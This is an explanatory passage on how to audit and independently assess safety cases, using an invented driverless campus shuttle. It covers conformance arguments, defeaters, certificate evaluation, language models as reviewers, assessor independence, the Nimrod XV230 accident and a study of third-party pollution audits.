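A trace table shows where the safety case answers a requirement, but not why the answer is good enough. Knowing where to look is enough for the hazard workshop in row 4, but for the braking tests in row 11 the reader also needs to know why the track is representative. A conformance argument gives this reasoning by breaking the claim that the case meets each requirement into smaller claims, until evidence can support every one.

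Graydon and colleagues, who proposed conformance arguments in 2012, give an example from IEC 61508, which requires readable source code and a review of every software module. In a trace table, a developer could cite its code review as evidence for both requirements, even if the reviewers had looked only for bugs. In a conformance argument, the developer would have to claim that the review procedure required reviewers to consider readability, that competent reviewers followed it, and that programmers rewrote whatever the reviewers could not understand. An auditor can check each of these claims separately.

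They also expect written arguments to reduce disagreement between assessors. Two people are more likely to disagree about whether a test plan is "adequate" than about whether it would catch errors in the program's branches and loops, given a stated measure of how much of the code the tests exercised. Graydon and colleagues showed a conformance argument for aircraft software to certification auditors from the United States and Europe, who said it helped them understand an unfamiliar kind of evidence. This is encouraging, but the proposers reported these reactions themselves and did not compare audits done with and without such an argument.

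Written arguments take time, and some evidence, such as an attendance list showing who attended, doesn't need one. A sensible compromise is to keep a trace table for every requirement and write arguments only for those that leave room for interpretation. For the shuttle, these are the requirements that ask the developer to argue a point, and any others that a team could meet as worded without achieving their purpose, as with the code review.

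The developer must also decide where the conformance argument belongs. Loba and colleagues propose one argument for conformance to standards and another for compliance with the law, both separate from the argument that the vehicle itself poses no unreasonable risk. They keep both in the safety case, under an argument about the development process, because following recognised standards and the law is a reason to trust that process. They argue from practical experience that this separation makes discussions with different audiences clearer and would let a certification agency and a lawyer each receive the part they need. The legal argument also requires someone to first translate the law into engineering requirements, and courts have given little guidance on how to interpret it for automated vehicles.

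The separation also makes it harder to substitute conformance for evidence about the vehicle. In *5 Criteria for Credibility*, the MIT computer scientist Jackson (2013) calls statements such as "built using IEC 61508" arguments by delegation. He gives them minimal credibility and considers them acceptable for consumers but not for producers. That seems a little harsh, because a good process does prevent some mistakes. But the shuttle's developer has the braking data, so it has no excuse for citing a standard instead. If the conformance argument sits in its own branch, a reader can ignore that branch and check whether claims A, B and C are still supported.

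When Koopman last updated his FAQ in 2021, people were still working on example safety cases for UL 4600, so developers had no model to copy. *Experimental Conformance Evaluation on UBER ATG Safety Case Framework with ANSI/UL 4600* (Taguchi and Ishikawa, 2021) describes a trial conformance evaluation of the framework from Uber's self-driving unit.

### Signs of a weak self-audit

The most common way to fill a cell without answering the requirement is to repeat the requirement. If the standard asks the developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the claim becomes "The remaining risk is acceptable". UL 4600 makes this tempting because it lets developers set their own target. A useful test is to fail any claim that another company could paste into its own case unchanged. "The shuttle stops at least 2 metres short of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead" is specific enough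 to pass. It is also specific enough to check, and a team that tried it on wet leaves would find that it is false there.

An auditor can easily spot heavy reliance on one document by counting how often each title appears. A high count isn't necessarily a problem, since a hazard log may be proper evidence for a dozen requirements. Missing page numbers are more suspicious, as the shuttle's safety plan showed. A run of "not applicable" entries that give the same stock reason, or none, suggests that someone went through the list looking for rows to remove.

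A table completed after the decision to release is harder to recognise, because every cell may be full and accurate. Its dates and editing history usually show that one person filled in all the rows within a few days, that no row was ever marked as a gap, and that some of the evidence is newer than the decision it supposedly informed. If the university had already announced an opening date for the shuttle, whoever reached row 33 would have been under pressure to find some existing document about doors and cite it. A late table that was filled in honestly still has some use as a record, but it could not have changed the decision.

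### Looking for support

Even a careful self-audit is weakened by the fact that the people doing it want the case to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that the shuttle is safe will look for test results that support claim A, and may stop after finding enough of them. An engineer who had to work out how the shuttle could kill someone would probably run different tests. A trace table does not correct this bias, because it has a column for evidence in favour of each claim but none for evidence against it.

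A developer can give its safety case to people whose job is to show that the system is unsafe. These reviewers can see from the written claims exactly what the developer believes and look for exceptions. This seems useful, but only if they are capable of finding those exceptions.

Kuramitsu warns that self-assessed cases can become "self-righteous". No regulator oversaw his programming course, so he had the people involved review each other's claims. Each element of the case carried its author's name. The developer claimed that students' work would never be lost and cited the repository that stored it. The operator, who would have to deal with a failed disk, objected that there were no backups. The operator raised nine objections to the developer's claims before the service opened.

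The operator's own claims were challenged much less. The operator claimed that the servers could expand to handle more traffic, but had never tested this with real traffic. The teacher and Kuramitsu, who owned the service, trusted the operator's expertise and did not challenge the claim. Then the server went down during a class. The developer found some bugs, but it took three weeks to discover that traffic had grown faster than the servers could expand. The case was based on the assumption that 100 students would work from home, with at most five connected at once, but a class of 40 had logged on together.

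The operator's review of the developer's claims led to ten revisions of the case, and the teacher's review of the operator's claims led to two. Kuramitsu attributes the difference to the reviewers' expertise. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on a single project with nothing to compare it to, where a failure could not have injured anyone. Both reviewers had good reason to look for faults, but the operator knew enough to find them in the developer's work, while the teacher did not know what to ask about the servers.

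The invented shuttle's developer also tried a hostile review, giving two of its software engineers a day to describe accidents that the safety case did not rule out. They knew the detection software well, and every accident they described involved it and was already in the hazard log. The developer had not invited a campus gardener, who might have asked about leaves, or a bus mechanic, who might have asked about water under the floor.

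After the review, the developer added a column to its trace table for the strongest objection to each claim. The cell for claim A3, about whether the test track matches the loop, is empty. To interpret the empty cell, a reader needs to know who looked for an objection and what they know about braking on that road.

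## What can be judged when the evidence is missing

In early July, the developer of the invented shuttle gives the university its argument and trace table, but none of the reports behind them. The university wants an early opinion, so it passes both to a reviewer. The reviewer can judge whether a stopping distance of 7 metres would be short enough and identify what would have to go wrong for the argument to fail, but cannot tell whether the shuttle stops in that distance. What else the reviewer can conclude depends on why the evidence is missing.

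### Why the evidence is missing

Some evidence may not exist yet. Claim B2 is that no single failed part prevents a safe stop. In July it has no supporting evidence, because the tests, in which the developer will disable the shuttle's parts one at a time, are due on 10 September. SCSC calls this an aspirational claim. Such claims are normal early on, and ISO 26262 allows a developer to plan its arguments before it has the evidence and to release the safety case in stages. The reviewer can judge whether B2 would help the case if the tests went well, and whether the tests could reveal that B2 is false.

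SCSC warns that aspirational claims can become self-fulfilling, and says the planned work should include a search for evidence against them as well as for them. July is a good time to ask the developer which test result would make it withdraw B2, because nobody has a result to defend yet.

Other evidence exists but is confidential. The supplier of the shuttle's brake controllers refuses to release its failure data and offers a certificate instead. It may have good commercial reasons, but they are not evidence of whether the controllers work. The reviewer should record the claim as unverified, not false, and ask whether someone the university trusts could read the data under a confidentiality agreement.

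The braking report is missing because the developer cited it but didn't attach it. The reviewer should ask for it and set a deadline. If the developer refuses, the reviewer treats the report as confidential evidence. If nobody can find it, the claim has lost its support. Meanwhile, the reviewer can check that the citation gives a version, a date and page numbers. During the self-audit, a request for page numbers revealed that four claims rested on tests the team hadn't run.

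Sometimes there is no evidence because there is no system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Some templates, such as one for a standard will, need only a few details filled in, while others leave the difficult thinking to the user. Bloomfield and colleagues offer theirs as a starting point for developers to adapt. A reviewer can look for kinds of harm that a template leaves out, but can't conclude whether a product is safe or conforms to a standard.

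Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary AI model with a trillion parameters, based on the argument that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. They count the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. For evidence, they describe the reports that a developer would need, such as the results of capability tests. They do not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound. Since nobody has built the model, readers cannot judge whether it meets the limit, but they can still usefully argue about why the limit is one in ten million, or whether capability tests could ever establish a risk that small.

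A published template can look much like a real safety case whose owner has kept the evidence private, since both contain claims but no reports. A reader can usually tell them apart by checking whether the document names a specific version of a system and the setting in which people will use it.

### Kelly's four steps

In a 2007 workshop paper, Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a procedure for reviewing arguments, and SCSC used it in the GSN standard. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises its four steps: understand the argument, check that it is well formed, check that it is fully expressed, then criticise it. Each step is harder than the last and depends on the ones before it.

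A small part of the invented shuttle's case is enough to try them on. Under claim A, the developer claims that the shuttle stops at least 2 metres short of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. It gives three premises:

- A1. The brakes engage within 0.4 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out.
- A2. On the test track, the shuttle then stops within another 5 metres.
- A3. The test track matches the loop in asphalt, slope and wetness.

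Together, A1 and A2 give the stopping distance of 7 metres, which leaves 3 metres to spare.

To understand the argument, the reviewer identifies the claims, their context and the evidence cited for them, and works out how they connect. The reviewer can do this without seeing the evidence itself, though it can take a long time. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to extract the argument from so much text may end up commenting mainly on presentation. The shuttle's argument is short, so the reviewer soon notices that A3 has a different role from A2. If A3 is false, A2 may still be true, but the reviewer can infer little from it about braking on the loop.

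Checking that the argument is well formed doesn't require the evidence either. It means looking for circular reasoning, claims with no support cited and evidence with no clear purpose. The shuttle's argument passes. It would have failed as circular if the developer had supported A3 by pointing out that the shuttle also stops short of pedestrians on the loop, because that is what the argument is supposed to establish.

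An argument is fully expressed if a reader can understand it without guessing. A reader can't tell from A2 whether the shuttle was empty or full of passengers during the tests, and "wetness" in A3 could mean damp asphalt or standing water. The reviewer needs the developer's definitions and test conditions to settle these points, but doesn't need the test results.

Finally, the reviewer asks whether the premises together are convincing enough. The GSN standard suggests considering coverage, relevance and robustness, among other things. The reviewer can examine coverage from the text alone. For example, A3 lists three properties of the road but omits ice and anything lying on the surface, which would also affect braking.

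Robustness is roughly how much could change before the conclusion failed, and here the reviewer can calculate it. To stop 2 metres short, the shuttle must stop within 8 metres. It travels 2 metres before the brakes engage, which leaves 6. From 5 metres a second, stopping in 6 metres requires a deceleration of at least 5² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 2.1 metres per second squared. The developer's figures imply 2.5, so the claim fails if braking is more than about a sixth weaker on the loop than on the track. The reviewer can now ask whether braking falls below 2.1 anywhere on the loop at any time of year. It does fall below 2.1 on the leafy bend in November, but nobody knows this in July.

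Relevance is harder to judge without some of the evidence. The reviewer would need at least the test plan to find out whether the "pedestrian" was a moving dummy or a cardboard figure. Without reading the braking report, a reviewer can only guess whether the shuttle stopped in 5 metres and whether the engineers measured the distance properly, so the review has to stop before those questions.

### Defeaters and fallacies

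The reviewer's question about weak braking could lead to either of two kinds of defeater. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. A measurement of 1.25 metres per second squared on the bend would rebut the shuttle's stopping claim. The developer's survey date, 9 June, undercuts A3 because a June survey can't show what the road is like in November. The reviewer writes this in the table's empty cell for objections to A3.

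A reviewer who has only the argument will mostly find undercutting defeaters, because rebutting a claim usually takes facts that the argument doesn't contain. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless a convincing argument shows otherwise. The developer therefore has to answer a reasonable doubt about A3 even if the reviewer can't confirm it, and can't just reply that nobody has proved anything wrong with A3.

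The developer might answer this one by testing the brakes on a surface as slippery as any it expects on the loop. If it can't do that before the university's decision on 1 October, it could restrict the service to the summer months. Either answer would change the argument, as Bloomfield and colleagues expect when developers deal with defeaters.

They suggest finding defeaters by considering common sources of doubt, such as untreated hazards, personal bias and thin testing, or by building a counter-case to refute the claim. They held two workshops where people from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists new notation for this kind of argument. An author can now draw a challenge to part of a diagram and mark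 that part as defeated, so later readers can see which objections people raised and what became of them.

Some arguments contain fallacies, which are errors in the reasoning itself that more evidence of the same kind won't fix. Circular reasoning is one example. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention reasoning from the specific to the general and misapplying a sound rule.

Suppose the shuttle's developer argued that because the shuttle stopped for every pedestrian in the tests, it always stops for pedestrians. All testing involves generalizing from particular cases, which is a fallacy only when nothing in the argument explains why the tested cases represent the rest. A3 is supposed to provide that explanation for the braking tests, so if A3 is weak, the whole argument is weak.

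As an example of a misapplied rule, suppose each of the two brake controllers fails on one trip in 1,000. The developer multiplies these rates and concludes that both will fail together on one trip in a million. This is only correct if the failures are independent, but a leak under the floor panel they share could disable both. A reviewer can spot the unstated assumption without seeing any failure data, but needs a drawing of the shuttle to check whether it is true.

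A change in a word's meaning between documents can be harder to notice. "Safe stop" could mean any halt in the failure test records but only a halt clear of the fire lane in the hazard log. Both documents could be accurate and still not support the same claim.

A fallacy in a safety case means that the argument fails, but the conclusion might still be true. For example, a shuttle may have excellent brakes even if its safety case is badly argued.

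### Judging a certificate without its evidence

To accept the certificate for the shuttle's brake controllers, the reviewer has to trust someone else's judgement of evidence the reviewer can't see. This is common in engineering, and the ISA Working Group's *Assessment of Safety-Related Compliance Claims (SRCC)* (2014) sets out a method for deciding whether to accept such claims. A compliance claim can be anything from a data sheet or an informal letter to a formal certificate, and is meant to save each new assessor from evaluating all the evidence again. The guidance covers the claim as presented, not the underlying evidence. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) hosts the guidance, but it is not official IET policy.

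The assessor writes down the criteria before reading the claim, which makes it harder to grant a convenient exception later, and tries them out on claims already known to be good or poor. The assessor then considers:

- whether the claim is relevant to this product, use and environment;
- how independent and competent the issuer is;
- whether the claim covers every requirement it mentions and identifies the evidence for each;
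- whether the document is genuine and still in date.

The ISA Working Group suggests rating each property green, yellow or red. It cautions that with numerical scores, a high mark in one area tends to make up for a low mark in another. For evidence, a claim rates high if it identifies every document and revision behind it, and low to zero if it gives little or no traceable information.

In the invented example, the certificate covers revision B of the controller in vehicles that run inside warehouses. The shuttle has revision D and runs outdoors in the rain, and the certificate mentions neither difference. Under the guidance, good marks on other criteria generally cannot make up for a lack of relevance, so the reviewer rejects the certificate without seeing the failure data. The developer also cites its own bench tests for the same claim, so that row of its trace table still has some evidence.

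This kind of scrutiny lets an assessor reject a claim for good reasons and with little effort. An assessor who finds a claim insufficient must also list the additional evidence that would make it acceptable. For example, the assessor can ask the supplier for a certificate that covers revision D in wet conditions, which the supplier may be able to provide without revealing trade secrets.

A yes is less secure, because it depends on trust in the issuer. The ISA Working Group expects assessors to learn to trust independent, accredited issuers and, in some situations, to spend less effort checking that their claims are complete. This seems reasonable for a type of valve that certifiers have tested for decades, but it is riskier for new technology, where even a competent issuer may not know which tests matter. The guidance partly allows for this by deliberately rating every issuer medium-to-low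 at best in sectors without a suitable accreditation system.

The shuttle's trace table is also a compliance claim. The developer issued it and is neither independent nor accredited for the purpose, so the guidance would rate it low on both independence and accreditation. When the table gives a claim's status as "existing evidence", the reviewer knows only that the developer believes the evidence exists.

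### Language models as reviewers

Much of this work involves reading long documents closely, so researchers have tried giving it to language models. Yu and colleagues converted four published assurance cases drawn in GSN to structured text and had four models review them. These included cases for a pain-relief pump and for the component of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts trajectories, as well as a security case for an instant-messaging server.

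Each model reviewed each case separately for each of Kelly's four steps. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: bare instructions, instructions with a detailed procedure, and the procedure plus a worked example. They ran every combination five times, which gave 960 reviews. One researcher then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

| Model | Overall, bare instructions | Overall, procedure and example | Usefulness on well-formedness, procedure and example | Usefulness on criticism, procedure and example |
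|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 3.50 | 3.55 |

Better instructions helped every model. With the fullest instructions, three of the four were clearly more useful for checking form than for criticising the argument, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was poor at both. This roughly fits Kelly's ordering, since criticism takes more knowledge of the system.

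The models made mistakes even about form. They all missed some unsupported claims. In the pump's safety case, two different claims had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support when only one did. When a case cited a document that the researchers hadn't been able to supply, the models also tended to treat its absence as a fault in the argument. A careful human reviewer would record the document as not seen and ask for it.

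The models also rated the assurance cases themselves. Their average ratings looked similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but their individual ratings hardly agreed. Agreement ranged from –0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so a developer would have learned very little from a reassuring rating by one of these models.

Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could not measure what share of the real faults the models found. They also didn't compare the models with human reviewers or have the models check any test reports. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but they still can't determine from the text of an argument whether a report they weren't given supports the claim.

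Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them. For the shuttle, a model would be an easy way to look for empty cells, repeated labels and claims that merely restate the requirement. A person would have to check each item it reported and look for any it had missed.

### Counting the shuttle's requirements

The university asks the reviewer how much of the standard the invented shuttle's case meets. The trace table permits two very different answers.

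On structure alone, 38 of the 40 requirements (95 per cent) look answered, because each has either a claim or a reason why it does not apply. If the reviewer leaves out the claims that rest on planned evidence, the number falls to 28 (70 per cent). That includes 24 claims whose evidence exists, according to the developer, and the 4 reasons.

Even 28 is a maximum, because the reviewer hasn't checked any claims against evidence. The reviewer hasn't opened the reports behind the 24 claims, and some may not show what the developer thinks they show. The reviewer already doubts claim A3, which is one of the 24.

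The 95 per cent shows how much of its argument the developer has planned, which is useful to know three months before the decision. The 70 per cent is an upper limit on how much of the case could already have support. Neither figure measures how safe the shuttle is or how likely it is to conform eventually.

Percentages also don't show which requirements are missing, just as numerical scores let strong areas make up for weak ones. Both of the shuttle's gaps concern mandatory requirements, so closing one would bring the case to 97.5 per cent, but it still wouldn't conform.

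### A conditional verdict

The reviewer has judged whether the conclusions would follow if the claims at the bottom of the argument were true, but has no basis for saying that those claims are true. A favourable verdict on structure therefore has to state that condition. A reviewer who shortens "the argument would support the claim if the braking report is right" to "the shuttle stops in time" is asserting something they never checked. The condition belongs in the same sentence as the favourable finding, rather than in a note at the back, because the university's managers may read only the summary.

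Unfavourable findings don't always need a condition. The table shows two gaps where the case is missing claims, and no test report could fill them until those claims are made. The reviewer can therefore say that the case does not yet conform.

A verdict for the invented shuttle might read:

> This review compares the argument and trace table in version 0.8 of the safety case, for version 3.2 of the software, as they stood on 1 July, with the first edition of the standard. The reviewer saw none of the evidence and has no opinion on whether the shuttle is safe. The case does not conform at this date because it contains no claim that answers requirement 33 or requirement 38, both of which are mandatory. It would answer all 40 requirements if the developer closes both gaps with adequate claims and resolves the objections below, if the evidence for every claim exists and supports it, and if the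 four reasons for setting requirements aside are correct. The evidence for ten claims does not exist yet. The developer surveyed the loop only in June, so claim A3 does not cover the rest of the year. The shuttle must brake at about 2.1 metres per second squared or more to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. The developer should show that braking stays above this figure throughout the loop in every month of service, or restrict the service. The reviewer does not accept the brake controller certificate as evidence for this shuttle because it covers a different revision and environment.

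The developer may find the last sentence harsh after three pages of careful work on its argument. But a university manager who saw only "38 of 40" could easily assume that the reviewer had formed a favourable opinion.

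## Who may act as independent assessor

The university managers in the invented shuttle example can't judge a braking report themselves, so before 1 October they will have to rely on someone who can. That person must also be willing to give them bad news. Froome (2005), in *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, describes how the role works in Britain. Assessors should be protected as far as practicable from pressure to change their opinion, and a searching assessment should help their careers rather than damage them.

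### Where the pressure comes from

An engineer who helped design the shuttle's brakes would have to find fault with their own work and would share the design team's assumptions. An engineer from another team avoids those problems but may report to the manager who promised the opening date. Even an assessor with a separate manager may be paid from the project's budget, in which case the project's managers can cut short an unwelcome assessment by paying for fewer days. Whoever decides on the release has to weigh the cost of delay as well as the risk, which can affect how they read the evidence.

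Suppose the shuttle's developer offers its head of quality as the assessor. She designed no part of the shuttle, so she is independent of the design team. But she is not independent of the shuttle project, because she reports to its director, it pays for her department, and she signs the release form.

The people who decide on release can ignore an assessor who has no part in the decision. DE&S (2011), the part of the UK Ministry of Defence that buys and supports military equipment, accepts this in its guidance on independent safety auditors. The auditor gives a second opinion and has no executive authority, so the customer may overrule the auditor but should record a robust justification. The university could therefore open the shuttle service against its assessor's advice, but it would have to record why, and showing that record after an accident would be embarrassing.

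Independence also makes an assessor hard to manage. According to Froome, a project team may hesitate to dismiss an ineffective assessor because it would look like interference, and an assessor who senses that the team resents the scrutiny may stop pursuing problems. He suggests judging assessors by how much of the safety argument they have covered. This seems fair to both sides, since an assessor can cover the whole argument whether or not the final opinion is favourable.

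### Grades of independence

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has four grades of independence for the people who check a developer's work.

| Grade | Who may do the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but anyone who does it must not have produced the work |
| I1 | Someone other than the people who produced the work |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, who reports to a different direct superior |
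| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The required grade of independence depends on the automotive safety integrity level, a rating from A to D that reflects how badly a hazard could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily those involved could avoid the harm. A functional safety assessment needs grade I0 at level B, I2 at level C and I3 at level D. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every level, because the hazard analysis sets the level. If the grade for this review varied with the level, a team that underrated a hazard would also lower the independence required of whoever checked the rating.

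IEC 61508 distinguishes between an independent person, department and organisation. One of its tables sets the minimum level of independence according to the worst likely consequence. For the middle two levels of consequence, the minimum rises if the design is complex or new, or if the developer has little experience of similar designs.

| Worst consequence | Minimum for a familiar design | Minimum for a new or complex design |
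|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Person | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Person | Department |
| Several deaths | Department | Organisation |
| Very many deaths | Organisation | Organisation |

A loaded shuttle that ran into a queue of students could kill several of them, and few people have experience of driverless shuttles. Under this table, an independent organisation would therefore have to assess the shuttle.

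The assessing organisation can belong to the developer's company. IEC 61508 lets a company use its own assessment unit if the unit has the necessary skills and its management and resources are separate from those of the development project. DE&S considers an entirely separate organisation highly desirable. If a project can't arrange one, it may be able to justify using a sister company of the contractor, or a department that is independent of the project all the way up to the board.

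These grades describe an assessor's position on an organisation chart, which makes them easy to check, but they are a weaker guide to the pressure the assessor is under. A consultant who earns most of his income from one developer would pass at every grade in both tables because he belongs to a separate organisation, even though he can't afford to lose that client.

### Inside or outside the company

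UL 4600 accepts either an internal or an external assessor. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, developers don't have to hire UL's assessment business or any other outside firm.

An internal assessor has some advantages. They already understand the system, know which engineer keeps the failure data, and can read confidential reports without waiting for lawyers to negotiate an agreement. They can also start while the design exists only on paper. If the same people assess several projects, as DE&S recommends, they learn the field faster and treat the projects more consistently.

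An external assessor doesn't depend on the developer for a promotion, so outsiders have more reason to believe a favourable opinion. This matters for driverless vehicles because a UL 4600 assessment report covers how far the developer has met the requirements but not what the safety case contains. The developer doesn't have to publish the case either, and if it doesn't, the public has to go by who assessed it.

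Froome thinks a company may reasonably refuse an assessor from a competitor, even one who signs a confidentiality agreement, because the assessor can't forget what they have read and might reveal some of it by accident. He admits that excluding competitors makes it harder to find someone who knows the field. The problem is probably worse in a young industry, where many of the people who understand driverless braking work for rival developers.

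In the invented example, the university appoints and pays an external team, at a fee fixed in advance. The developer and the university receive every report at the same time, as DE&S advises for its contractors and project managers, so the developer can't ask for a milder version before the university sees it. The university also wants a shuttle, so it isn't neutral, but it has less to lose from a delay than the developer.

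### Competence and conduct

An independent assessor needs to be able to follow the failure analysis. Froome divides the necessary competence into technical, auditing and behavioural. Technical competence covers safety engineering in general and the particular technology. Auditing competence includes interviewing staff, following up signs of trouble and reaching a judgement. Behavioural competence matters most when a project is short of time and money, because the assessor has to hold a position firmly without quarrelling in every meeting.

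One person rarely has all of this, so Froome and DE&S both prefer teams. For the shuttle, the university needs at least someone who knows vehicle brakes and someone who knows detection software. It also needs a way to check their claims about themselves. When Froome wrote in 2005, the only British scheme in which a third party assessed the assessors had very few registrants. He expected projects to rely instead on ratings by the assessors' own employers and on the assessors' accounts of their experience. A university with no safety engineers would struggle to judge those accounts.

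The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) sets out ten requirements for assessors who adopt it. They must be demonstrably competent and free of anything that might call their impartiality into question. Under the accompanying guidance, they should justify both points in writing, and tell the client in writing if a conflict of interest arises later. Their rigour must be proportionate to the risk, and their reports must separate fact and evidence from opinion. They should leave out trivial points, such as typing errors that don't change the meaning, because these distract readers from the safety issues.

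The guidance also recommends avoiding subjectivity in findings, on the grounds that an assessor can't adequately defend subjective opinions. That is hard to reconcile with the assessor's job, which is to form a judgement. The most useful reading is probably that every opinion needs a reason someone else can check. For instance, the doubt about the shuttle's claim A3 is a judgement, but the date of the road survey supports it.

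If the client rejects a judgement about safety, the assessor must do their best to inform the people responsible for the system. Where appropriate, the assessor should tell the client's employer or the safety authority about the danger. This is a lot to ask of someone who depends on clients for future work. Assessors can seek advice from their professional body, but the ISA Working Group acknowledges that some don't belong to one.

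Assessors may give only general advice, such as how to interpret a standard or what usually follows from choosing a technology. They can't tell the developer which design to adopt or how to deal with a particular hazard, because they would later have to judge their own suggestion. Froome describes a classic case in which a contractor asks the assessor to rewrite an unsatisfactory passage of the safety case. The assessor should decline to rewrite it but can point to published guidance or a similar project. Refusing to explain what is wrong with the passage would be unhelpful.

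The invented shuttle's reviewer came close to the limit in July by telling the developer, in the verdict, to show that braking stays above 2.1 metres per second squared all year "or restrict the service". Asking for evidence is part of an assessor's job, but a restriction is a specific remedy. If the developer adopts it, the reviewer will find it harder to object later that it is too weak. The university therefore has good reason to give the full assessment to other people.

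### Auditor, assessor or adviser

British defence projects have had trouble with these boundaries since 1991, when the ministry published Interim Defence Standard 00-56, its first standard to require an independent safety auditor. Froome, one of the standard's principal authors, originally called the role "independent safety assessor". A steering committee changed "assessor" to "auditor" late in the drafting, and he reports that people have disagreed about the scope of the job ever since.

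The title "auditor" gave contractors a possible excuse to withhold data. A contractor could argue, for example, that an auditor only checks whether people followed the plan and so doesn't need the figures behind a claimed failure rate. Froome disagrees, arguing that safety is a property of the equipment, not of the process that produced it, so nobody can form an opinion on it without examining the equipment.

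The term "adviser" caused further confusion because an independent safety adviser has the same initials as an independent safety auditor. DE&S tells projects not to use "ISA" for advisers and recommends writing "Independent Safety Auditor" in full. Projects that need detailed advice should hire separate consultants. Even the full title is ambiguous, because in the ministry's nuclear work an independent safety auditor audits only processes and other people make the assessment.

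Standards that set goals without prescribing methods make it harder for the assessor to stay independent. They need more interpretation than older standards, so developers ask the assessor for help. Froome welcomes this as long as the assessor remains independent, but a developer with a deadline will often want an answer specific enough to use.

DE&S produced its guidance after a review of its safety management. It had set up the review in response to an accident in which an independent adviser was among those who failed to notice what was missing from a safety case.

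### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot duct. Haddon-Cave (2017) told Britain's Nuclear Industry Association that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because they couldn't reach that part of the aircraft and no automatic extinguisher covered it.

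The aircraft's safety case was prepared from 2001 to 2005, according to the review's executive summary, which the training company Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The duct had been a hazard since about 1969, and two later modifications increased the danger. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the accident.

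BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". These groups overlap, since Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written little more than a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately didn't disclose how much work was left.

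QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. It had never clarified its role, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* adds that QinetiQ's task manager either signed off reports he hadn't read or approved the sign-off. The ministry's project team didn't read the reports carefully either. It then classified H73 as "tolerable", which the review found it plainly was not.

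Anyone who counted the open hazards, even without understanding fuel systems, should have asked why the work was considered ready to sign. An audit of form alone, which is mainly what the 2020 edition of UL 4600 called for from assessors, would probably have caught the problem.

QinetiQ had no clear duty to check the safety case, although it was a separate company from the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and so independent on paper. The review also criticises the project team for failing to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. DE&S now tells projects to give every auditor written terms of reference, and describes this as a key finding of the review.

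Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The ministry was also under financial pressure, with a target of cutting its logistics costs by 20 per cent in five years. The review made independence one of its four principles and recommended an independent airworthiness authority. It also recommended bringing the writing of safety cases back in-house and renaming them "risk cases". Writing the cases in-house is compatible with independent oversight, because the people who run an aircraft are well placed to describe its risks, and someone who doesn't answer for its budget is better placed to judge the description.

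Haddon-Cave investigated this one accident in hindsight, and one case can't show how often assessors sign what they haven't read. To find out how common false assurance is, someone has to check many audits against the facts.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

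As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and people at the plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 200 to 300 dollars. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

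The two-year experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. Half the plants in each region stayed under the old system. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
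- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- From the start of the second year, auditors knew that their pay would depend on how well their readings matched the repeats.

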